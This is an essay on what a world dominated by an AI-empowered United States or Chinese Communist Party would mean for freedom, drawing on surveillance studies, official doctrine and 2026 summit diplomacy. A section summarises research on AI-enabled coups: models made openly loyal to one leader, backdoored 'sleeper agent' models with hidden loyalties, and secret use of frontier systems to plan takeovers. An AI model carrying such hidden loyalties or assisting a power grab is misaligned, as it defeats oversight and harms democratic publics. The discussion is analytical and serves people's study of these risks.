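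The second stage put networks of street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. To measure their effect, Xu used a list of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. The average county had 0.13 detentions a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, nearly doubling the number. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where police arrest far more activists. The list certainly misses people, but Xu looked at how each county changed over time, so differences in how fully counties report matter less.

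Surveillance therefore made repression more precise, increased it, and partly replaced welfare. This counts against the idea that a ruler with perfect information would be gentle. It also suggests that some of the Party's generosity was meant to keep people quiet, and a ruler who needed nobody's goodwill could stop it. Alexander would reply that generosity would cost almost nothing after a singularity.

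One of Xu's results does support Alexander's view. By 2017, the counties with cameras were arresting no more activists than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have locked up most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, and the data can't show which. The other counties may also have installed cameras by then. If the police had run out of dissidents to arrest, then repression did fall when the threat fell, but that would not mean people were freer.

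Fewer arrests can also mean that more people are keeping quiet. Xu later found that surveillance discourages people from taking part in politics (summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar*, 2022). People rarely resist digital surveillance because they hardly notice it. Chen and Zhan report in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people under surveillance in China follow everyday rules more closely and watch one another, but that these effects fade as they get used to being watched. A ruler who wanted obedience for its own sake might then have to keep punishing some people to remind the rest of the surveillance.

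### Rulers who relaxed and rulers who didn't

The Party's history is evidence against the idea that rulers become more tolerant as they grow more secure. The Party gave people much more freedom after 1978, when the country was poor and the Party was still recovering from the Cultural Revolution. Since 2012 China has become far richer and the Party has had no organised opposition, yet *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes tighter control of civil society, the media and the internet than under Xi's two predecessors. Most people are still much freer than they were under Mao.

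A defender of Alexander can say that Xi didn't feel secure. He took power soon after the Arab Spring had toppled several dictators, and in 2013 a secret Party directive warned officials about the dangers of constitutional democracy and an independent press. But if the leaders of the strongest Chinese government in two centuries still felt threatened, it isn't obvious what would reassure them. Stalin had crushed every organised rival by 1937, yet in the next two years his police shot nearly 700,000 people.

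Taiwan looks like a better case for Alexander, though its president, Chiang Ching-kuo, was also under pressure to reform. The Nationalist Party kept the island under martial law for 38 years and ended it in 1987, when Taiwan was prosperous and the party was strong enough to hold the presidency until 2000. But activists had founded an illegal opposition party in 1986, and the United States, which sold Taiwan its weapons, wanted reform. A ruler who dominated the world wouldn't have to please a foreign protector.

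The best evidence for Alexander is Singapore, whose rulers became milder as they became more secure. The same party has governed since 1959, and people there are now richer on average than Americans. In 1963 the government detained more than a hundred of its opponents without trial. It still has that power but now uses it mostly against suspected terrorists, and in 2022 it repealed the ban on sex between men. But people still need a permit to protest almost anywhere outside one small park, and ministers can order corrections to online posts they consider false.

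None of these rulers was as safe as Alexander's would be. They all had to worry about generals, neighbours or voters, so we can't tell from history what a ruler with nothing to fear would do. Even Alexander's ruler might fear the few people close enough to take over the AI, and keep purging them. My best guess from this record is that a Party without rivals would arrest fewer critics than it does now, but would have less reason to loosen its control over religion, language and upbringing, because much of that control never came from the Party's fear.

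### Free speech that changes nothing

OscarD describes a future halfway between today's China and a free society. Everyone would know that overthrowing the government was impossible, and tiny drones could stop anyone who tried violence, so the government would have no need to police opinion and people could say whatever they liked. OscarD has doubts about this, since entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed, but tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than exists in China now.

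If a ruler with no rivals did stop repressing people, a woman in Chengdu could publish a history of the Tiananmen killings, join a church and call the leader a fool without being punished. She still couldn't vote him out or stop a law she hated. For someone who cares only about welfare, her freedom to read, worship and argue without fear would be most of what matters.

But free speech also makes people better off by correcting the government's mistakes. Rulers learn what is going wrong and come under pressure to fix it. A ruler with nothing to fear from complaints might welcome the information, but he would feel no pressure to act on it, and information alone is sometimes not enough. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China at top speed, local officials reported harvests that didn't exist while people starved. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to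 Mao about the campaign's failures. Mao dismissed him and pressed on, and tens of millions of people died. A superintelligent adviser would make such blunders less likely, but only if the ruler took its advice.

People who value self-government for its own sake will care much less about this freedom. A woman of 40 whose kind parents choose her job, home and husband, and let her complain as much as she likes, may be comfortable, but she isn't running her own life. On this view, a whole population in her position has lost the main thing political freedom is for, even if everyone in it is happy. Letting towns and clubs run their own affairs, as they might in Alexander's private utopias, would help, but the ruler could end that at any time.

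That last problem matters on the welfare view too, and it has a precedent. In 1784 Immanuel Kant praised Frederick the Great of Prussia for telling his subjects to argue as much as they liked, as long as they obeyed. Kant thought a king with a large, disciplined army could allow this, while a republic wouldn't dare to. This is close to Alexander's argument. Frederick died two years later. His nephew, who inherited the same army, was devout and disliked what the philosophers were writing about Christianity. He introduced stricter censorship in 1788 and reprimanded Kant by name in 1794. Kant promised to stop writing about religion and published nothing more on it until the king died.

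## What each government says its order is for

The example of Frederick's nephew suggests that much would depend on the beliefs of a ruler with no rivals, which is a reason to read what the Party and the American government say they want power for. Both publish a lot about this, mostly for foreigners, and much of it is promotional.

### What the Party tells its own officials

In April 2013, five months after Xi Jinping became leader, the Party's General Office sent officials across China a confidential notice about dangerous ideas. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text, and ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is a full translation.

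The notice lists seven ideas for officials to resist. The first is "Western constitutional democracy", which the Party defines by features such as separation of powers, competing parties, general elections, independent courts and an army that belongs to the nation rather than to a party. The second is "universal values", the claim that freedom, democracy and human rights apply to everyone. The list also includes civil society, journalism free of Party discipline, and histories that dwell on the Party's mistakes. The Party's usual objection is that the idea would weaken its leadership. Under the notice, officials must allow "absolutely no opportunity or outlets for incorrect thinking or viewpoints to spread".

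On this evidence, the Party's first priority would be to preserve its own rule. Every institution in the Party's definition of constitutional democracy helps make rulers obey the law or leave office.

The notice gives some support to Scott Alexander's view that Xi represses people out of fear. In it, the Party blames "Western anti-China forces" for spreading these ideas, and it would have no such forces to worry about if it dominated the world. But the Party also calls the ideological struggle "perpetual", and many of the people it complains about are Chinese citizens who signed petitions or wanted officials to disclose their wealth. It would still face those critics even then.

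The Party includes democracy and freedom in its list of "humanity's common values", along with peace, development, fairness and justice. Xinhua's *Pursuing Shared Human Values* (2022), which appeared in the Party's main theoretical journal, credits China with a "unique path to socialist democracy". The government calls this "whole-process people's democracy". In a December 2021 text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2021), it says that the essence of the system is the people's status as masters of the country. In practice, officials consult the public about laws and plans, and citizens vote for the lowest level of people's congress, but they can't vote the Party out.

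Some Chinese Marxists want more than that. Cai Xia taught for many years at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. In *Advancing Constitutional Democracy*, Cai argues from Marxist premises that the Party should make constitutional democracy its own mission. The Party expelled Cai in 2020. Someone who shared Cai's reading of Marx could in principle come to lead the Party, as Gorbachev came to lead the Soviet one, but Document 9 requires officials to keep such people from being heard.

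### What Beijing offers other countries

Xi's main slogan abroad is "a community with a shared future for mankind". He began using it in 2013, and it has been in China's constitution since 2018. With it, he promises peace and shared prosperity among countries that each keep their own political system. In October 2023 Xi applied the idea to AI in his Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative asks governments to respect one another's sovereignty. It opposes using AI to manipulate opinion in other countries or interfere with their social systems, and it opposes groups of countries that try to keep AI from others.

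Xi gave the latest version on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four "observations":

1. Countries should encourage open source and share the technology.
2. AI should stay secure and "always under human control", and no country should put its own security above that of others.
3. AI should not erode "the diversity of world civilizations or the uniqueness of cultures of different countries".
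4. The United Nations should have an important role in a global system of rules, and poorer countries should get help to catch up.

He also announced 5,000 training places for developing countries and the opening in Shanghai of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

Much of this would appeal to people who distrust the Party, but none of the four observations mentions the rights of individuals. The promise of human control is about misaligned AI and doesn't specify which humans would have control. The third observation protects the cultures of countries, so Uyghur culture, which has no country of its own, would have only Beijing to protect it.

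Xi also assumed throughout the speech that no single country would be in charge. He said that AI should be a symphony rather than a solo, which the leader of the second-placed country would naturally want. He did not explain how China would behave if it had no rivals left.

### All under heaven

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that world politics goes wrong because every government looks after its own country and nobody looks after the world. He wants to revive *tianxia*, "all under heaven", the idea behind the Zhou kings' claim, about 3,000 years ago, to order the whole world they knew. A *tianxia* includes the whole world, so it has no foreigners or permanent enemies. Unlike an empire, Zhao argues, it would attract countries to join voluntarily by making all of them better off.

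But if an order has no outside, dissenters have nowhere to go. The political scientist William Callahan has questioned whether Zhao's scheme would end hegemony or just create a new one. Zhao has also proposed a theory that treats human rights as a kind of credit, which society gives everybody in advance but can withdraw from people who don't fulfil their duties. A critic's freedom would then depend on who decides what those duties are.

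Jiang Shigong, a legal scholar who once worked for Beijing's liaison office in Hong Kong, is less idealistic. In a 2019 essay, he argues that empires have shaped most of history and that the system of equal sovereign states has always partly hidden this. He describes the order led by Britain and then America as the first version of a world empire. He thinks it has no solution to inequality, failing governments and cultural decay, which leaves room for someone else to build a better version.

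Neither Zhao nor Jiang sets policy, and the United States also has professors with alarming views. The two matter here because they treat sovereign states as a stage that the world may pass through, whereas Xi treats sovereignty as the foundation of everything in his speeches. If China came to dominate, its leaders could use respectable Chinese theories to justify dropping the rule of non-interference.

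### Washington's plans for winning

American documents describe the AI race in far more detail than the world that would follow it. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its main AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. In its opening, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in technology a national security imperative for the United States. He also wrote that breakthroughs in fields like AI could "reshape the global balance of power", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The plan then covers faster innovation, more data centres and power plants, and the export of American AI to allies.

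Taken literally, "unchallenged" means something close to a decisive strategic advantage, which is more ambitious than anything in Xi's keynote. The plan has a good deal about jobs, industry and military strength but little about how a country with that much power should treat everyone else.

Vice President JD Vance came closer to stating a purpose at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He promised to keep American AI from becoming a tool of authoritarian censorship and warned other governments that buying from authoritarian suppliers meant chaining themselves to a master. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also warned against letting China take the lead.

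Sam Altman of OpenAI made a fuller case about values in the *Washington Post* in July 2024. He thought the world could choose only between AI led by democracies, which would spread its benefits widely, and AI led by authoritarian governments, which would use it to strengthen their own power. If authoritarian governments led, he expected that they would force companies to hand over users' data and would find new ways to spy on their own citizens. His remedies included better security and many new data centres, which OpenAI also needed for its own business.

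The Trump administration has moved away from the language of universal rights. In Riyadh in May 2025, Trump criticised Westerners who had lectured the Middle East about how to live and govern. The White House's National Security Strategy, published late that year, says the United States wants good relations with other countries without imposing democracy on those with different traditions. It makes an exception for Europe, where it calls for encouraging resistance to the continent's present course. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", which countries would get largely by adopting American technology (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

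The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from late September 2026, concerns safety. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House is considering making them binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). The commitments would help reduce the risk that a company loses control of its AI, but they don't limit what a president could do with an AI that obeys.

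Americans asked what a US-led order would preserve would probably mention the Constitution before the Action Plan. That is a fair answer, but they would be relying on a document written in the 1780s to limit a power that the current strategy describes only as dominance.

### Three summits and two sets of minutes

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their governments published different accounts each time. Liu (2026) writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the US advertised deals from the May summit in Beijing, while China advertised a doctrine. The White House reported agreement that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that Chinese statements at the time confirmed neither.

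After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which use almost identical words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI throughout. Since the two governments give different impressions of what they agreed about a name, their reports of larger promises also need checking.

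They also differ over the word "respect". The Chinese text bases the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said respect means accepting each country's sovereignty, its choice of social system and its core interests, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The title of the American fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), mentions fairness and reciprocity but not respect.

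Xi has been more cautious than Trump in public about rules for AI. In September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. They apparently agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting.

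Bessent was more definite the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's usual line about keeping AI under human control. In 2024 both governments made a narrower promise in writing, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Until they also put the agreement Bessent described in writing, it is weak evidence of what either would do in a war.

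The eight outcomes that China listed in September cover topics such as tariffs, drugs, Iran and two giant pandas for a zoo in Atlanta, but not human rights.

### Rights for people or for countries

These aims reflect a disagreement about whether individuals or countries are entitled to be left alone. The American tradition protects individuals from their own government. The First Amendment, for example, stops Congress from restricting speech even when most voters would like it to. Under the Party's doctrine, each government decides what happens inside its borders, and other countries should not interfere.

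Suppose the president of a small country jails a newspaper editor for reporting that a minister took bribes. On the American view, the president has wronged the editor, and foreigners may say so and perhaps help her. On the Party's view, the case is the country's own business, and foreigners who press for her release are the ones breaking the rules.

Many people outside the West have reasons to prefer the Party's rule of non-interference. Their grandparents may have lived under Europeans who claimed to be civilising them, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq made foreign help with democracy look riskier. The rule may also reassure people who worry about the long run. If the Party dominated the world but kept strictly to its doctrine, Danes would still hold elections and publish what they liked, and the permanence claim would be false for everyone outside China.

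People who disagree with their own government would lose the most. Xu Zhiyong is a Chinese legal scholar who campaigned for officials to disclose their assets, one of the demands criticised in Document 9. Police detained him three months after the document was issued, and a court jailed him for four years. In 2023 another court gave him 14 years for subversion. He asked through his lawyers, from a detention centre in Shandong, for his essays to be published in English. Xu Zhiyong (2024) argues in *A Constitutional Blueprint for China* that democratic institutions are neither "Eastern" nor "Western" and belong to all of humanity.

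The Party's doctrine cannot easily account for someone like Xu. If each civilization has its own values, and the government says what they are, then a Chinese citizen who wants elections must have got the idea from abroad, though Taiwan's elections suggest otherwise. On a strict reading, foreign broadcasts, grants to human rights groups and public pressure for a prisoner's release also count as interference. Under an order that enforced this reading, dissidents everywhere would be at the mercy of their own rulers.

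### A rule among equals

Non-interference works well as a bargain between countries that can hurt each other. China stays out of other governments' affairs and asks them in return to keep quiet about Tibet. If China had a decisive strategic advantage, it would no longer need anything from them, so it would keep to non-interference only if its leaders believed in it or found it convenient.

China's treatment of weaker countries gives some idea of which exceptions it would make. In 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a writer in a Chinese prison. Norway's government doesn't choose the winner, but China froze political relations with it for six years. Relations resumed after Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. Hong Kong's national security law applies to offences committed abroad, even by foreigners, and since 2023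 the city's police have offered HK$1 million each for information leading to the arrest of some exiled activists.

All of these cases involve challenges to the Party itself. Beijing has shown little interest in how Norwegians run their schools or choose their parliament. But its official definition of its core interests has included China's political system since 2011, so almost any foreign movement that made one-party rule look bad could qualify for an exception. A dominant Party would probably silence its critics everywhere and leave much of local self-government alone, though it could widen the exception whenever it liked.

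The American doctrine has a similar weakness. The Constitution mostly protects citizens and people on American soil, and when the United States has promised rights to others, it has often been competing with a rival. In 1952 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to strike down racial segregation in schools, partly because segregation helped Soviet propaganda. The Court did so two years later. Without rivals, the United States would have one less reason to live up to its principles.

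### How much the words are worth

Leaders who need support have often promised freedom. In September 1945, when the Chinese Communist Party was competing with the Nationalists for American goodwill, Mao told a Reuters correspondent that he wanted a China with secret ballots at every level of government and Franklin Roosevelt's four freedoms. He took power four years later and never held those elections. This is the closest historical parallel to the present case, in which a government says what it will do if it wins.

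We can infer little about what a speaker would do afterwards from a public statement that pleases its audience and requires no sacrifice. Xi gave his keynote to foreign delegations whose votes and business China wants, and Altman's article was partly a request for infrastructure.

Document 9 is much better evidence because the Party did not mean outsiders to read it. When it appeared, ChinaFile's editors were confident that it was genuine but unsure whether it reflected the views of the whole leadership or only one faction. Later events make the single-faction explanation look unlikely. Fewsmith's *Debating Constitutional Government* describes how several publications attacked constitutionalism in response to the document. A crackdown on lawyers, journalists and academics followed, and in 2015 a Beijing court jailed the journalist Gao Yu for leaking it. Ten years after Document 9, the General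 Office was still telling law teachers to resist "independence of the judiciary", according to ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later*.

The Party's conduct therefore matched the notice for at least a decade. But the Party had a powerful rival during that time, so this record can't show whether a Party with no enemies would relax. It is stronger evidence that the Party wouldn't voluntarily give up its monopoly on power.

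NSC-68, a secret strategy document written by Truman's advisers in 1950 and declassified in 1975, described the defence of a free society in much the same terms as the president's speeches did. It also argued that measures against the Soviet Union, including covert and violent ones, would not compromise the American system as long as they fitted their purpose. Within four years the CIA had helped to overthrow elected leaders in Iran and Guatemala. American officials seem to have believed sincerely in freedom but to have made large exceptions to it when they felt threatened.

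Promises that require a government to give something up deserve more weight than speeches, but only while somebody can enforce them. In 1984 China signed a treaty with Britain that guaranteed Hong Kong's rights and way of life for 50 years from 1997. By 2017 China's foreign ministry was calling it a historical document with no practical significance, and Britain could do nothing about it. The US also gives something up with its export controls, because American companies lose sales in China. This shows that Washington badly wants to stay ahead, but not what it would do with the lead.

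### What has changed since 1949

The Party's foreign doctrine has changed several times. In 1954 China and India adopted the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which include non-interference. In the 1960s Mao called for world revolution and sent weapons to communist rebels in South-East Asia, while the Five Principles stayed official policy. Deng Xiaoping wound down support for the rebels and concentrated on trade. Xi has gone back to promoting ideas abroad, though so far he has asked other countries to respect China's system rather than copy it.

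At home, the Party's claim to lead has hardly changed. In the 1980s its general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, tried to separate the Party from the day-to-day work of government, but he lost his post during the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. In 2018 the legislature wrote the Party's leadership into the main text of the constitution and removed the presidency's two-term limit. The Party has been open to changing most other policy, as its reversal on private business shows.

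American doctrine has moved further on who counts as a person with rights. In 1949 much of the South stopped Black citizens from voting, and a campaign that appealed to the country's founding texts won the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Doctrine on foreign policy changes with the president. George W. Bush announced in 2005 that American policy was to seek the end of tyranny in the world, but in 2025 Trump promised not to lecture autocrats. An AI that locked in the American policy of 2005 would have created a very different order from one that locked in the policy of 2025.

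Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations in 1974 that if China ever became a superpower and bullied other countries, the people of the world should oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it. They could not do this if the Chinese government had a decisive strategic advantage.

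## How far American institutions would restrain an American victor

Deng said the people should overthrow a superpower that bullied others. Americans have milder remedies, since voters can remove a president, judges can stop him, states can refuse to help him, reporters can expose him and companies can turn down his business. If these checks still worked after an American victory, a US-led order could correct its mistakes in a way that one led by the Chinese Communist Party could not. But nearly all of them depend on people doing what the law requires, such as the officials who must carry out a judge's order to release a prisoner.

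### Officials who refuse

In March 2004 the White House wanted the Justice Department to renew a secret surveillance programme that George W. Bush had started after the September 11 attacks. James Comey, the acting attorney general, thought part of it was illegal and refused. Bush renewed it without his approval, then backed down when Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Four months later a secret court approved much the same collection of internet records under a different law, so the refusal did more to change the programme's legal basis than to stop it.

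Refusals by officials mattered more after the 2020 election. Georgia's secretary of state declined Donald Trump's request to "find 11,780 votes". Senior Justice Department officials told Trump they would resign together if he appointed an attorney general who backed his claims of fraud. Vice President Mike Pence refused to throw out electoral votes.

A president who wanted to overturn an election today would need lawyers to write the opinions, clerks to alter the rolls and soldiers to guard the buildings. Any of them might refuse or talk to a reporter, but AI could do most of their jobs. He would also have less reason to fear prosecution, because the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity for official acts in 2024. He could pardon his helpers, as Trump pardoned nearly everyone convicted over the attack on the Capitol.

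### Taxpayers, judges, states and reporters

A government that needs people's work has to keep them reasonably content. In January 2019, a 35-day government shutdown ended hours after the absence of a few air traffic controllers delayed flights into New York. The federal government also gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on people's incomes and wages. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself from a handful of companies, as some governments do from oil. A general strike would then hardly hurt it, and people would have little leverage beyond their votes.

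Courts take time to restrain a government. In 1942 the army began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and held them in camps. The Supreme Court upheld the removals in December 1944. The same day it ruled that the government couldn't keep holding citizens whose loyalty it accepted, but by then many had spent more than two years in the camps. If AI packed a century of progress into a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, a two-year delay would span 20 years of progress. AI could help judges work faster, but they would still need people to carry out their rulings.

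The states run elections and have their own police. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) describes a March 2025 order in which Trump tried to make voters prove their citizenship and to impose federal rules on vote counting. A federal court permanently blocked the order that October, and the government appealed. In December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the National Guard in Chicago over Illinois's objections. These rulings worked because the administration obeyed them. No state has an advanced AI system of its own, and a governor's few thousand guardsmen couldn't do much against a federal drone army.

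Reporters depend on people inside the government who are willing to leak. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting the phone records of most Americans. If AI systems had been doing his job, there might have been nobody to expose the program.

### Three ways to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to take over even a well-established democracy.

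One route to a coup is to make AI openly loyal to a single person. This route suits a president, who already commands the armed forces. As the military automated, he could insist that its systems treat his instructions as final, and say that this was only the normal chain of command. Without announcing a coup, he could then start by ignoring one court ruling, and might face no consequences.

Another is a hidden loyalty, which the head of an AI company would be well placed to use. The company's engineers could train a model to behave normally until a certain moment and then serve the person it was secretly loyal to. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that something like this is possible. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the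 behavior. If the army, the police and the banks all used a secretly loyal model, the person it served could control all three. The model could also pass its loyalty on if it helped to build its successor.

The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. An AI company uses its newest model before anyone else, and if progress became very fast, a few months' head start could equal years of progress at today's pace. The company's chief executive could secretly have thousands of copies of the model look for flaws in military networks or plan a takeover. A president could get the same advantage by taking control of the leading laboratory on national security grounds.

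A coup also needs force or legal authority. In an interview summarised in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson distinguishes between military coups, takeovers by private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and takeovers by elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. A company head would have to subvert an army or build one, and someone might notice the factories needed to build it. A president already has an army and a legal claim to obedience, and so is probably the greater danger.

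Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the best systems. These measures mean giving up simple obedience. An AI that does whatever its operator intends gives its power to the operator, regardless of constitutional limits. A perfectly obedient AI would be more like German soldiers from 1934, who swore an oath to Adolf Hitler personally, than like American officers, who swear one to the Constitution.

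A military AI designed to be loyal to the law would still need someone to tell it what the law is. In February 2025 Trump ordered all employees of the executive branch to treat his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law as controlling. An AI that followed the same rule would accept any order the president called legal. It could follow the courts instead, but they usually rule after the government has acted.

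### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused a demand from its own government. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year military agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the military used the model.

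In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't foresee. The two sides' positions differed in practice because American agencies can legally do a great deal of surveillance, such as buying data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant.

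On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk", under a law Congress had passed to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a risk.

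Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced, also on social media, that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Some agencies began cutting off Claude the same day, and about a dozen had acted within a week. Human officials could have waited for a lawyer to check whether the order was legal, but many didn't.

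Under Secretary Emil Michael made the formal case for the designation in a four-page memorandum, where he called Anthropic hostile and suggested that it might disable Claude during a war. Two days after the date on the memorandum, he emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government also kept working with Anthropic on its stronger model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency began using it.

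Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures in late March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down the designation and the wider bans. But Hegseth had made a second designation under a separate 2018 law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one.

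Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both sides of that decision. Anthropic told the court it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that good motives make no difference under the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered sabotage and deception but not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so the vote didn't simply follow party lines.

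Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

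An American company can refuse its government, sue it, win part of the case and stay in business. In China, the entrepreneur Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the share sale of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Ma didn't sue, and he disappeared from public view for almost three months. A 2017 Chinese law also requires companies to help the intelligence services when asked.

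Anthropic's refusal hurt the company much more than it hurt the American government. Hegseth told Amodei that the military had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said its deal had safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Because several laboratories are at the frontier, no company head can easily get exclusive access to the best AI. But this competition also makes companies a weaker check on a president, because the government needs only one of them to agree.

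Hegseth's side also had a reasonable argument. Amodei, unlike the president, was not elected. If a company could decide which operations its AI would support, its chief executive would have power over the military without any constitutional authority. The majority's worry that Anthropic could change Claude through training is a mild version of the fear of hidden loyalties. Americans who want neither the president nor the company to make the final decision would need Congress to set the limits, which it hadn't done in this dispute.

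### What has happened to the checks since 2001

The American system found and corrected many of its surveillance abuses, but slowly. The bulk collection of phone records that Snowden exposed began in the weeks after September 11. In 2015, about 14 years later, an appeals court found it illegal and Congress ended it. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had also improperly searched a foreign intelligence database for information about racial justice protesters, suspects in the Capitol attack and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

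In 2025 the pressure on the checks came more directly from the president. Trump issued more than 220 executive orders that year, more than in his whole first term. Freedom House reports that he withheld money Congress had voted for and spent other money without its approval. In August he cancelled billions of dollars in foreign aid by a method no president had used for about 50 years, and the Supreme Court let him proceed without deciding whether the method was legal. His administration also froze university grants and investigated media companies, and some of the universities and companies settled. The Speaker kept the House of Representatives out of session for 54 days.

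The public could still push back. During an operation in Minneapolis in January 2026, federal immigration officers shot dead two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Bystanders' videos contradicted officials' accounts of the shootings, many people protested, and the administration wound down the operation in February.

Freedom House, a research group in Washington, gives each country up to four points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. In its latest report, which covers 2025, the United States scored 81 out of 100, down from 84. Only one other free country fell as far, according to Freedom House. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reports that this was the lowest American score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, and the same as South Africa's. China scored nine, the same as in Freedom House's *Freedom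 in the World 2025* (2025). Its political rights score was minus two out of 40, because Freedom House deducts points from governments that try to change a region's ethnic make-up. If the United States kept losing three points a year, it would reach China's level in 24 years.

V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks thousands of experts about their countries and adjusts for differences in how harshly they score. On its zero-to-one scale of liberal democracy, China has scored about 0.04 for years. The American score fell from roughly 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, and V-Dem stopped classing the country as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years.

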